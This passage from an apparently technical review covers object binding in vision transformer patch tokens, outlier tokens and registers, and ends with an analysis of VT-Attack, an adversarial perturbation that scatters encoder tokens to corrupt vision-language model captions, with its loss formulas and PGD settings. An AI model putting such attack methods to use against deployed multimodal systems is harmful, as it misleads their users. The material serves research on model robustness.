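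Most pairs of patches in ADE20K belong to different objects, so always predicting "different" is correct 72.6% of the time. A single threshold on the distance between two tokens reached 77.2% accuracy, and the quadratic probe reached 90.2%. K-means uses the same distances as the threshold but adapts to each image. Li and colleagues report that plain cosine similarity did worse than the probe. However, their printed formula has a minus sign that would give similar tokens a lower same-object score. Unless the sign is a misprint, the comparison is weak evidence against cosine similarity.

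### Accuracy and training objectives

Li and colleagues repeated the test on large vision transformers trained in other ways. One was a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in the pixels of an image after most of its patches are hidden. The last column below gives the share of the baseline's errors that the probe removed.

| Encoder | Training signal | Best accuracy | Errors removed |
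| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "different" | none | 72.6% | 0% |
| DINOv2-Large | agreement between crops, hidden-patch features | 90.2% | 64% |
| Supervised ViT-L | ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 42% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | captions | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE ViT-L | hidden pixels | 76.3% | 14% |

The low MAE score suggests that the architecture alone doesn't produce binding. Li and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 learns it by being trained to produce matching outputs for different crops of one photograph, because features of whole objects survive cropping. Training on labels and captions, which name objects, may also help a model link patches of the same object.

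The table doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, since the encoders also learned from different images. CLIP, tested in the version that LLaVA uses, may also have been at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues cut each photograph into crops of 224 by 224 pixels for it, while DINOv2 processed each photograph whole. Tokens in separate crops could not exchange information, even if they lay on the same object.

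Two controlled comparisons support the view that training matters. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) compares vision transformers that have the same design but were trained with different parts of the DINO objective. Training a model to produce matching outputs for two large crops of the same image was enough to give corresponding parts of different elephants similar features. When the crops came from two different images, the features looked speckled. The researchers judged this by eye from coloured maps of the patch tokens.

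*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues, 2022) compared CLIP's design with a modified one on the same 12 million image-caption pairs. The modified model's image encoder started from DINO's weights, and its text encoder also started from different weights. Its summary vector took the largest value of each channel across the patch tokens, instead of coming from the class token. The overlap between patch groups and true object regions was 47.5% for the modified model, compared with 37.3% for CLIP's design.

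The finding on MAE is less certain. In *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023), Adeli, Ahn and colleagues marked a point in each of 1,020 test displays made from everyday photographs and compared the patch there with all other patches, using the query, key or value vectors of the last layer. MAE separated the marked object from the rest of the image better than the original DINO but not as well as DINOv2. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) also reports that MAE learns to cluster patches. MAE's tokens may group well by general similarity without marking individual objects in a way that Li and colleagues' probe could detect.

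### Distance between patches

Patches of one object usually lie close together, so a probe can score well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how much of the signal survives at a distance. The probe trained on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. Singal then took only same-object pairs and fitted the probability that the probe joins them, as a function of their distance $d$ in patches:

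$$P(d) = a\, e^{-d/\lambda} + c.$$

The length $\lambda$ sets how fast the signal fades, and $c$ is the level at which it settles. For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the probability on the COCO photographs fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 beyond 15 patches, with $\lambda \approx 5.5$ and $c \approx 0.43$. For CLIP, $\lambda$ was about 7.6 and $c$ about 0.42. For MAE, the probe did little better than guessing, so there was no decay to measure.

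When Singal held distance fixed, object size hardly affected the decay, but large objects contain more pairs of patches that are far apart. In ADE20K, the probe joined 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects of two to four patches and 61.6% on objects of 64 or more. A dog that fills half of a 256-patch photograph covers 128 patches, so its head and tail may share only a weak same-object signal.

Singal points out that some decay is unsurprising, because neighbouring patches look alike. A more informative result is that the probe wrongly joined patches of two different objects 12 to 13 percentage points more often when the objects had the same class. The gap remained when Singal matched the pairs for distance and, separately, for object size. With cosine similarity in place of the probe, the gap was only 5 to 6 points. Singal takes the constant $c$ to be this class signal, which doesn't fade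 with distance. The evidence for that link is weaker. It is that the two quantities rise and fall together over four layers in each of two models.

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) describes a stricter test. It compares pairs of patches only from objects of the same category, such as two zebras, and matches same-object and different-object pairs for distance and direction. The score is the chance that a same-object pair ranks above a different-object pair, so guessing gives 0.5. In eight encoders, including CLIP, the cosine between two tokens scored only 0.55 to 0.63. Queries, keys and attention weights from the best heads scored 0.62 to 0.81. A vision-language model receives the tokens, not the queries and keys, so it doesn't get this stronger signal directly. A trained probe might still extract more from the tokens than cosine similarity does.

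### A feature part and a binding part

To describe what the probe picks up, Li and colleagues write the token of patch $i$ as a sum,

$$h_i = f_i + b_i.$$

The feature part $f_i$ holds texture, colour, shape and the like. The binding part $b_i$ holds whatever marks the patch as belonging with certain others. Take two identical cars A and B in one picture, and compare the patch on A's left headlight with the patch on B's. The feature parts should nearly cancel, leaving

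$$h_{A} - h_{B} \approx b_{A} - b_{B}.$$

Li and colleagues placed four identical red cars in an image and computed the differences between the first car's patch embeddings and those of each other car. The differences formed three separate groups along three directions, one group for each of the other cars. They conclude that the part of the embedding that marks which patches belong to the same object occupies few dimensions.

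The groups may simply reflect position. Every patch of the second car sits at the same offset from its counterpart on the first, so a code for position alone would also produce one group per car. The paper's definition of $b$ includes such differences in position. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish "belongs to the second car" from "lies in the right half of the picture".

Photographs rarely contain identical patches, so for photographs they multiply each token by the probe's matrix $W$ and use the product as the token's binding vector. They acknowledge that they are assuming this isolates binding from features.

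The signal also changes with depth. In a picture of two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat, the early layers of DINOv2-Large grouped patches with similar surfaces. The middle layers grouped patches of the same car. Towards the final layers, the probe increasingly grouped all the red cars as one object, and the tokens carried less information about position.

### Clusters of classes and parts

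K-means compares whole tokens, so differences in the feature part can outweigh differences in the binding part. For example, two dogs might each have $m$ head tokens and $m$ body tokens, with heads and bodies differing by 6 in one direction and the two dogs differing by 2 in a perpendicular direction. Splitting the tokens by dog leaves every token 3 from its cluster centre, for a total within-cluster scatter of $4m \times 9 = 36m$. Splitting them into heads and bodies leaves every token 1 from its centre, for a total of $4m$. K-means therefore puts both heads in one cluster and both bodies in the other, even though a quadratic probe could tell the dogs apart perfectly.

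*Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) reports clusters of tokens from a whole dataset. In the base version of a DINOv2 model, the clusters mostly grouped tokens by animal (cats, bears, elephants and horses). In the large version, faces of several species fell into one cluster, and legs and necks formed others.

The foreground adjusted Rand index measures how well a grouping of object patches within one image matches the true objects. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random groups. In *Objects as Addresses*, clustering final-layer tokens scored 0.289 on objects of the same category, while clustering a part of the queries that directs attention to a region of the image scored 0.615. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) reports 0.354 for DINOv3 tokens on ADE20K and 0.423 for an encoder trained to separate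 objects, which still leaves many patches in the wrong group.

Clusters can also reflect patterns that the encoder adds to every image. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) fed encoders white noise, which has no spatial structure. The last layer's keys in DINOv2 and DINOv3 still formed smooth or grid-like patterns across the image. In DINOv2-Base, the few directions behind these patterns accounted for 53% of the variance on photographs. When they scaled those directions down, a standard grouping method found an object correctly in 65.4% of photographs, up from 47.7%. They trace the problem to training with a patch-level loss, so better patch features don't always come with cleaner object clusters.

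*Which Direction to Choose?* (2025) finds that a learned dividing plane usually separates meanings better than cosine similarity does. In an image of two dogs, a k-means cluster that an attack scatters may have covered one dog, both dogs or only their heads. An attack could also erase the binding part of the tokens and leave the k-means clusters nearly intact, because the feature part accounts for most of the distance between tokens.

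### Attention heads that follow contours

Some attention heads respond to contours that continue from one patch into the next, a cue that people also use to group features. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) drew two identical blobs close together, so that colour and texture could not distinguish them, and trained quadratic probes to tell whether two patches came from the same blob. They then rotated the patches or shuffled their positions within each blob, which broke the outlines but kept each patch's contents. The probe's best accuracy fell from 98.7% to 87.2% for DINOv2 and from 91.3% to 81.3% for a CLIP model, with a baseline of 50.1%.

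MAE did worst on Li and colleagues' photographs but scored highest on the whole blobs, at 99.0%, so it can evidently mark objects with clean outlines. Part of the drop in accuracy on broken outlines may come from unfamiliar images, because Tartaglini and Lepori's description suggests that the probes were trained only on whole blobs. Accuracy stayed above 80% without intact outlines, so the encoders also use other cues.

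To find the heads responsible, Tartaglini and Lepori slid one patch of a blob's edge in and out of line with its neighbours. They divided the neighbours' attention to this patch by their attention to a rotated copy of it. A ratio of 8 means a head attends eight times as strongly when the contour continues. Heads with high ratios were mostly in the first four layers, and largely the same heads responded to open curves and to objects in photographs.

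Tartaglini and Lepori then replaced the output of each of the five highest-scoring heads before the probed layer with that head's average output. At the most affected layer of each model, the probe lost more accuracy on whole blobs than on scrambled ones. The effect was usually more specific to whole blobs than when they disabled random heads, but they call the result somewhat preliminary.

Later heads seem to attend based on object membership. Li and colleagues found correlations of only 0.16 and 0.20 between attention weights and same-object scores in the middle layers. According to *Objects as Addresses*, these correlations may be low because patches of one object often attend to the same region but need not attend to each other. In one DINOv2 head, the average position each patch attended to could be used to distinguish body parts of the same person from those of different people, with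 a score of 0.935. Changing the part of the query that selects the region redirected the head to another object, which is causal evidence about where the head attends but not about any caption.

### Binding information in bits

Probe accuracy depends on the choice of pairs, which makes it hard to compare across datasets. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, propose a definition based on information instead. Let $O$ list which objects are present in an image, such as a red square and a blue circle, and let $Z$ be the encoder's output. The binding information in $Z$ is the mutual information of the two,

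$$I(O; Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z),$$

where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects and $H(O \mid Z)$ is what $Z$ leaves of it. A list $F$ of features would contain only "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", which fits a red circle and a blue square equally well. Subtracting $I(F; Z)$ leaves the information about which features go together. A probe's average prediction loss can't be lower than $H(O \mid Z)$, so probes give a lower bound on the binding information.

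Huang and colleagues made images of 18 objects, drawn from 64 combinations of colour and shape. The uncertainty $H(O)$ was 39.9 bits. A probe recovered 36.8 bits (92.2%) from the patch tokens of DINOv2-Large, while the best probe on the class token recovered 19.4 bits (48.5%). This is consistent with LLaVA's poor performance on questions about position when the class token was its only visual input.

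This kind of binding joins colours to shapes rather than patches to each other, and encoders can rank differently on it. When Huang and colleagues combined the class token with the average patch token, CLIP beat DINOv2-Large on three of four datasets. They also caution that a probe may find information that the network never uses.

### Shuffling the binding vectors

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its same-object signal by disturbing it only at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, where their probe worked best. They shuffled the binding vectors among the patches of an image, so that a patch of dog might receive the binding vector of a patch of grass. In a separate test, they used the true object outlines to blend each binding vector with the average for its object, or to replace it with that average.

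They then trained new linear segmentation heads on the altered network's final output, using part of ADE20K. Semantic segmentation labels each patch by class, while instance segmentation also separates objects of the same class. Both scores below are the average overlap between predicted and true regions. The training loss measures disagreement between the network's outputs for different crops of an image, so lower is better.

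| Change at layer 18 | Semantic score | Instance score | Training loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.14% | 35.14% | 0.6182 |
| Half the vectors shuffled | 41.03% | 31.39% | 0.6591 |
| All vectors shuffled | 39.20% | 28.19% | 0.6749 |
| Half-and-half blend with object average | 44.91% | 36.37% | not measured |
| Replaced by object average | 43.59% | 37.02% | not measured |

Fully shuffling the vectors lowered the instance score by a fifth but the semantic score by only a ninth, as one would expect if the vectors mark individual objects. Replacing them with the object average raised the instance score and slightly lowered the semantic one. The loss rose by 9%, but this figure includes only the image-level part of DINOv2's training loss, not the patch-level part. Li and colleagues report no control in which they shuffled an equally large but unrelated part of each token, so some of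 the damage may come from disturbing the tokens in any way. They say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance.

The shuffle is still close to an experiment that would test why attacked captions fail, which would break the links between tokens without changing their content. If the feature and binding parts separate cleanly, each token keeps its texture and class but loses its link to the rest of the object. The shuffle caused moderate damage. This kind of damage alone seems unlikely to make LLaVA describe a dog as a person holding a cellphone, though a segmentation head on DINOv2 is a very different system from LLaVA.

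An image perturbation differs from the shuffle in ways that mostly make it more harmful. It changes the pixels, and its effects pass through every layer, so it can alter features and binding at once. The attacker chooses its direction to do damage, whereas the shuffle is random and reuses vectors from the same image. Li and colleagues also trained their segmentation heads on the shuffled tokens, which let the heads adapt, while LLaVA's language model cannot adapt during an attack. A closer test would run the same-object probe on attacked photographs and check whether its accuracy falls before, after or as the k-means clusters break up.

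## When patch features lose structure without an attacker

When an object's patch tokens resemble each other, a simple algorithm can outline the object without labels. Ordinary training can damage this structure even without an attacker. Researchers have repaired the damage in several encoders, which gives some evidence of how much segmentation depends on the relations between tokens.

### Finding an object with a graph cut

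An early method, TokenCut, finds the main object in a photograph from the tokens of a frozen DINO encoder, the predecessor of DINOv2. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, treat the patches as points in a graph. They compare the patches' key vectors from the last layer. A pair with a cosine of at least 0.2 gets a link of weight 1, and any other pair gets a link of weight 0.00001. The aim is to split the set $V$ of all patches into two parts, $A$ and $B$, with the smallest normalized cut:

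$$\mathrm{Ncut}(A,B) = \frac{C(A,B)}{C(A,V)} + \frac{C(A,B)}{C(B,V)}.$$

Here $C(A,B)$ is the total weight of the links between $A$ and $B$. The denominators stop the method from cutting off a single stray patch. Suppose a dog covers 60 of 256 patches, all dog patches link to each other, as do all ground patches, and 300 links join the dog to the ground. Separating the dog gives a score of 300/3,900 + 300/38,716, or about 0.085. Cutting off a stray patch with links to itself and three others breaks only three links, but it gives a worse score of about 3/4.

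Finding the best split exactly would take too long, so TokenCut solves an eigenvalue problem similar to the one in spectral clustering. It takes the eigenvector for the second-smallest eigenvalue and splits the patches at the average of its entries. It treats the side with the most extreme entry as the object and draws a box around the connected region containing that entry.

The usual score, CorLoc, is the share of images in which the predicted box overlaps the box of a real object by at least half. On VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs, TokenCut scored 68.8%, while LOST, an earlier method that also used DINO, scored 61.9%. *Cut and Learn for Unsupervised Object Detection and Instance Segmentation* (2023) notes that TokenCut finds only one object per image, and that using further eigenvectors to find more works much worse. A high CorLoc therefore shows that an object stands out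 from its background, but not that the tokens separate two objects of the same kind, such as two dogs.

### Outlier tokens and registers

DINOv2 beat DINO on many tasks, but LOST worked badly with it. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced the problem to a few patch tokens with extremely high norms (vector lengths). In the largest DINOv2 model, most tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% had one above 150. These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40 and only after the first third of training. They were mostly in patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background.

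Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what the outliers contain. A probe recovered the patch's position from 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of outliers. Probes trained to identify the type of aircraft in an image were 17.1% accurate on ordinary tokens, 79.1% on outliers and 87.3% on the class token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses the tokens of uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

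Outlier tokens with large norms distort clustering. *SINDER* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2024) reports an average norm of 434.0 for outliers and 57.6 for other tokens. With those norms, if k-means left all the tokens of a 256-patch image in one cluster, six outliers would add roughly as much within-cluster scatter as the other 250 tokens together. K-means would therefore tend to give the outliers their own cluster, even though their patches may lie far apart in the background. Comparing cosines instead of distances doesn't solve this, because the outliers in one image point in nearly the same direction. They were 3.1 degrees apart on average, compared with 72.8 degrees for patch tokens in general.

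Darcet and colleagues gave the network somewhere else to store this information by adding extra learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discarding them at the output. They retrained three kinds of encoder from scratch, with and without four registers, including DeiT-III, which learns from labels, and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP's training method. With registers, the high norms disappeared from the patch tokens of all three.

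| Encoder | Registers | LOST, VOC 2007 | Segmentation, ADE20K | Accuracy, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | no | 35.3% | 46.6% | 84.3% |
| DINOv2 | yes | 55.4% | 47.9% | 84.8% |
| DeiT-III | no | 11.7% | 38.9% | 84.7% |
| DeiT-III | yes | 27.1% | 39.1% | 84.7% |
| OpenCLIP | no | 38.8% | 26.6% | 78.2% |
| OpenCLIP | yes | 37.1% | 26.7% | 78.1% |

Object discovery improved far more than segmentation, probably because LOST, the discovery method, compares tokens with each other, so a bad token can distort its result for the whole image. The segmentation head labels each token separately, which limits the damage from a few bad tokens to a few patches.

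Retraining changes every weight, so the gain could have come from better tokens everywhere. Two further results make this less likely. A position probe on the non-outlier tokens did about as well without registers (66.3%) as with them (65.8%). And LOST didn't improve for OpenCLIP, where Darcet and colleagues had run it on the value vectors of self-attention. The outliers were invisible in those vectors even without registers, so there was little for the registers to repair.

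### Repairing DINOv2 without retraining

SINDER, a method by Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, repairs a network that has already been trained. They had noticed that outliers point in nearly the same direction even in different images, which suggests that the direction comes from the weights. Repeatedly multiplying a vector by the same matrix usually turns it towards the matrix's dominant direction and can make it very long. They approximated each layer of DINOv2 by a matrix and multiplied these matrices together. After layer 20, the product's dominant output direction was very close to the real outliers' direction. The approximation assumes that the image has only one token, so it leaves out the mixing between patches.

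SINDER uses this direction to detect outliers, then trains the network to move each one towards a weighted average of its neighbours. It adjusts only the singular values of the weight matrices in the ten layers up to the first faulty one. These values set how strongly each matrix stretches its input. The repair used 30,000 images and took about six hours on one graphics processor.

The comparison below uses the largest DINOv2 model. The CAUSE method segments images without labels, and the ADE20K and ImageNet scores come from linear classifiers.

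| Model | CAUSE, Cityscapes | CAUSE, VOC 2012 | ADE20K | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 31.4% | 55.8% | 48.8% | 86.5% |
| Retrained with registers | 33.3% | 48.9% | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| Repaired with SINDER | 35.6% | 62.9% | 51.1% | 86.3% |

Removing outliers can't fully explain SINDER's gains. The register model also lacks these outliers, but on VOC 2012 it scored 14 points below the SINDER-repaired model and 7 points below the original. SINDER also trains for smoothness, which suits segmentation because neighbouring patches usually have the same label. In addition, the weights it changes affect every token, not just the faulty ones.

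The smoothing loss alone doesn't preserve the tokens' content. When Wang, Zhang and Salzmann let the repair change the singular values and biases of all linear layers, the ADE20K score dropped to 13.8%, and ImageNet accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier fell from 83.5% to 6.6%.

### Disputes over the outliers

Wang, Zhang and Salzmann also disputed that outliers store information about the image, since vectors that are almost identical in every image seem unable to do so. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, show how outliers can be nearly identical across images and still store information about each one. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the highest-norm register had an average cosine of 0.9989 between images because a few very large entries dominated the comparison. The rescaling step before self-attention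 shrinks these entries, and the matrices that compute keys and values can remove them. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, but a probe that uses only the second entry can tell them apart perfectly.

Researchers also disagree about which networks have outliers. Darcet and colleagues found them only in the three largest DINOv2 models they tested. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reports them in small DeiT-III and OpenCLIP models too. Baxevanakis and colleagues also warn against equating outliers with the bright spots in the class token's attention maps, because one large DINOv2 model had such a spot on a token with an ordinary norm.

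Jiang and Dravid (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the high norms to a small set of neurons in models including CLIP and DINOv2. At inference, they redirected those neurons' high activations to an extra, untrained token, and got results comparable to those of trained registers on several visual tasks. This result is better evidence than retraining that the outliers themselves do harm, because the learned weights stay the same.

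The underlying cause is unsettled. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) argues that training signals describing only the whole image, combined with attention that spans all of it, encourage the network to use background patches as a shortcut for representing the image's overall meaning. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) cites earlier evidence that registers don't remove every artifact.

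### Distances and readable content

A few large entries in the token vectors can also make distances between tokens a poor measure of similarity, even when the tokens' content can still be read out. Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues found this in MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden pixels, in *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024). They gave each patch of a street scene the label of the most similar patch in a small training set. The average overlap with the true regions was only 0.058, although a linear probe on the same tokens did reasonably well.

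Some of the 768 entries in each token varied far more than the rest and dominated the distances. Removing the 10 most variable entries raised the nearest-neighbour score to 0.170, and removing 200 raised it to 0.295. The linear probe's score did not drop, so those entries apparently held little useful information for the task.

An attack that inflates a few entries of the patch features could scatter the k-means clusters without removing the information that a later network needs. A projector, like a linear probe, can give those entries little weight, but only if it learned to do so before the attack.

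### Patch similarities during long training

Patch tokens can also get worse without producing any outliers. In *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025) tracked sixteen training methods that use no labels. With every method, the final network was worse at segmentation than a copy saved partway through training. Overfitting to the training images doesn't explain this, because DINO's score still ended four points below its peak when they trained and tested it on the same dataset.

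To diagnose the decline, Dai and colleagues ran k-means on patch tokens from many images and compared the spread within clusters with the distances between them. They also estimated how many dimensions the tokens effectively used. DINO's clusters became less separate, while the tokens of MoCo v3, another method, came to use fewer dimensions. Picking checkpoints by a combination of the two measures improved segmentation by 3.0% on average. Because the clusters span many images, the result is better evidence about separating kinds of things than about separating the objects in one photograph.

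*DINOv3* (2025) describes the same problem within single images, in a vision transformer with 6.7 billion weights. Accuracy on ImageNet rose throughout the initial training, but segmentation on VOC started to decline after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. At 200,000 steps, the tokens most similar to a chosen patch formed a smooth, compact region around it. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches were also similar to it. The model already had registers and its token norms stayed stable, so these patches were not the outliers that Darcet and colleagues had found. Patch tokens also became more similar to the class token, which suggests they were losing local detail.

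### Gram anchoring

The DINOv3 team's remedy, Gram anchoring, keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier checkpoint. The Gram matrix of an image lists the dot product of every pair of patch tokens. Let $X_S$ hold the tokens of the network in training, one per row and scaled to length 1, and let $X_G$ hold the tokens of the earlier checkpoint, called the Gram teacher. The added loss is

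$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \right\rVert_F^2,$$

which is the sum of squared differences between the two matrices. If a dog patch and a grass patch have a cosine of 0.2 in the teacher and 0.9 in the current network, the pair adds 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 to the loss, because it appears twice in the matrix. If the network rotates all its tokens together, the loss doesn't change. The tokens can therefore keep changing during training, provided their similarities to each other stay the same.

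The team applied this loss only after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. In a variant, the team gave the Gram teacher each image at double resolution, then shrank the resulting grid of tokens to the normal size.

| Gram teacher | Teacher's input | Segmentation, ADE20K | Accuracy, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | – | 50.3% | 88.2% |
| from 200,000 steps | normal resolution | 53.6% | 88.0% |
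| from 200,000 steps | double resolution | 55.7% | 88.0% |
| from 100,000 steps | double resolution | 55.7% | 87.9% |

Restoring the old similarities explains only part of the 5.4-point gain. Doubling the resolution, which gives the teacher finer detail than the network in training receives, added 2.1 points. The original losses also stayed active, and the one that trains patch tokens directly fell faster once Gram anchoring began. The tokens' content therefore probably improved along with their similarities.

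The clearest evidence that the similarities matter is that a Gram teacher taken after a million steps, whose own similarities had already degraded, gave worse results than the early ones. The Gram teacher affects the network only through the matrix of similarities, so that matrix must account for the difference. But a good matrix also indicates where objects begin and end, and the network may use this to improve each token. Shuffling the binding vectors in DINOv2 tested the relations between tokens more directly, because it altered those relations in a trained network.

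*HERO* (2026) has since used Gram anchoring to train an encoder for microscope images of tissue. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the effects of Gram anchoring depend on model size and the choice of teacher. With a DINO checkpoint as the teacher, a base-size model got better at matching the same point across different views. In a large model, the main improvement was that a probe could better recover a patch's appearance from the deeper layers. Restoring similarities within an image therefore doesn't necessarily restore the other information a token should contain.

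### Accuracy without good patch structure

ImageNet accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in the main comparisons of registers, SINDER and Gram anchoring. During DINOv3's long training, ImageNet accuracy rose while segmentation performance fell. Lappe and Giese found a mechanism that may partly explain this. In the last layer of the large DINOv2 models with registers, the class token attends more to the registers than to the patches. When Lappe and Giese restricted the class token to attend only to patches, its output no longer matched the normal one, and a classifier trained on the normal output did poorly. In the small models, the same restriction barely changed the output. The large models can therefore classify an image without relying much on their final patch tokens, although the information in the registers must have come from the patches in earlier layers.

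Encoders with similar classification accuracy can also differ widely in how well their tokens separate objects from background. *DINOv3* reports TokenCut results on the output tokens of many models. SigLIP 2, which was trained on images and captions, reached 89.1% accuracy on ImageNet but a CorLoc of only 20.5% on VOC 2007, while DINOv3 reached 88.4% and 66.1%. Some of this gap may depend on which vectors TokenCut receives, since the small DINO model scored 61.1% with output tokens in this test and 68.8% with keys in the original one. Still, a correct label for an attacked photograph is weak evidence that its token clusters have survived.

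SigLIP 2's low score also makes it harder to argue that language models need clear object clusters, because PaliGemma and several other vision-language models use encoders from the SigLIP family and describe ordinary photographs well. Their language models learned from those encoders' tokens, whereas an attack changes the tokens after training. A language model might work with weak clusters if it was trained on them, and still fail when an attack breaks up clusters it has learned to use.

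## VT-Attack: pushing tokens away from their cluster centres

Wang and colleagues explicitly targeted cluster centres in VT-Attack, the method that made LLaVA describe a dog as a person holding a cellphone. One of its three objectives grows as patch tokens move away from the centres of their original clusters. The attack ruins captions from eight vision-language models, but it is much less clear that breaking up the clusters causes this.

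### Three losses

VT-Attack is an encoder-only attack. Let $t_i$ be patch token $i$ of the clean image and $t_i'$ the same token after the perturbation. The first loss, which Wang and colleagues call the feature attack, measures how far the tokens have moved from their clean positions. With squared distance, it is

$$L_{\text{token}} = \sum_i \lVert t_i' - t_i \rVert^2.$$

For the second, they run k-means once on the clean tokens and record the centre $\mu_{c(i)}$ of each token's cluster. The loss measures the distance from that centre:

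$$L_{\text{centre}} = \sum_i \lVert t_i' - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2.$$

The centres and the cluster memberships stay fixed while the image changes. The paper's name for this part is the relation attack.

The third loss uses the class token and a caption of the image. It equals $1/(1+\cos)$, where $\cos$ is the cosine between CLIP's vectors for the attacked image and for the caption. The loss rises as the match gets worse, from 0.77 at a cosine of 0.3 to 1 at a cosine of zero. It can only be used on models whose image encoder has a matching text encoder.

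VT-Attack adds the three losses with equal weights and maximizes the sum by projected gradient descent. It starts from the photograph plus a little Gaussian noise and takes 1,000 steps of size 1/255.

Wang and colleagues added the centre loss because they thought the token loss might leave clusters intact. A token can move far from its clean position and still end up near the centre of its cluster. The language model could then still use the information that the cluster's tokens share. The centre loss is meant to prevent this by penalizing closeness to the centre.

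### What the centre loss measures

For squared distance, some algebra shows how the two losses are related. Take one cluster of $n$ tokens with clean centre $\mu$, and let $\mu'$ be the mean of the same tokens after the attack. Each token's offset from the old centre splits into two parts,

$$t_i' - \mu = (t_i' - \mu') + (\mu' - \mu).$$

Squaring and summing gives a cross term, $2(\mu' - \mu) \cdot \sum_i (t_i' - \mu')$. It is zero, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. What remains is the identity used earlier to separate scatter from displacement:

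$$L_{\text{centre}} = S' + n \lVert \mu' - \mu \rVert^2,$$

where $S'$ is the within-cluster scatter after the attack. The centre loss therefore goes up if the cluster spreads out, and it also goes up if the cluster moves as a block.

The offset can be split another way. Let $d_i = t_i' - t_i$ be the movement of token $i$, so that $t_i' - \mu = (t_i - \mu) + d_i$. Squaring and summing now gives

$$L_{\text{centre}} = L_{\text{token}} + 2 \sum_i (t_i - \mu) \cdot d_i + S.$$

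Here $S$ is the clean scatter, which does not depend on the perturbation. The middle term is positive when tokens move outward from the centre and negative when they move inward. So the centre loss is the token loss with a bonus for outward movement.

Four tokens at (0,0), (2,0), (0,2) and (2,2) show the difference. Their centre is (1,1) and their scatter is 8. Each change below moves every token by a distance of 3, so the token loss is always 4 × 3² = 36.

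| Change | Token loss | Outward term | Centre loss | Scatter afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tokens move by (3,0) | 36 | 0 | 44 | 8 |
| Each moves straight out from the centre | 36 | 33.9 | 77.9 | 77.9 |
| Each moves in through the centre and out the other side | 36 | −33.9 | 10.1 | 10.1 |

The first change leaves the cluster intact, yet the centre loss rises from 8 to 44. The second breaks up the cluster. The third is close to a reflection through the centre, so the four points form nearly the same square as before, but each corner belongs to a different patch. If these were patches of a dog, the ear's token might now resemble the tail's original token. An exact reflection would put each token on the opposite corner, giving a token loss of 32 and a centre loss of 8.

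That third case is the one Wang and colleagues were worried about. How often it can arise depends on how far the attack moves the tokens. For any perturbation,

$$\left(\sqrt{L_{\text{token}}} - \sqrt{S}\right)^2 \;\le\; L_{\text{centre}} \;\le\; \left(\sqrt{L_{\text{token}}} + \sqrt{S}\right)^2,$$

and the inward and outward moves in the table reach the two limits. Suppose an attack moves tokens ten times as far as their typical clean distance from the centre. The centre loss then has to lie between 81% and 121% of the token loss. Tokens can't travel that far and stay close to home, whichever loss the attacker uses. The centre loss has a distinct job only if the displacement is comparable to the clean spread, and the paper does not report that ratio.

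We can also expect the third case to be rare, because CLIP's tokens have 1,024 entries, and in so many dimensions two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. Unless the encoder is most sensitive in the inward direction, a token pushed away from its clean position will move mostly sideways relative to its centre. The outward term would then be close to zero, and the token loss alone would move tokens away from their centres.

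The two losses do differ at the start of the attack. On the clean image every $d_i$ is zero, so the token loss has no gradient and the attack needs the random noise to start. The centre loss already has a gradient, which pushes each token directly away from its centre. With respect to token $i$, the two gradients differ by the fixed amount $2(t_i - \mu)$. The token loss's gradient, $2d_i$, grows as the token moves, so the outward push matters less as the attack proceeds.

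Adding the two losses together does not create a new goal either. For squared distance,

$$\lVert t_i' - t_i \rVert^2 + \lVert t_i' - \mu \rVert^2 = 2\left\lVert t_i' - \tfrac{1}{2}(t_i + \mu) \right\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert t_i - \mu \rVert^2.$$

The last term is constant, so the combined attack pushes each token away from a point halfway between its clean position and its cluster centre.

The analysis above assumes squared distance. Wang and colleagues computed the losses with either mean squared error or the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. They don't specify which one produced which result. The identities do not carry over directly to the KL version.

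### Translation, dispersion and reassignment

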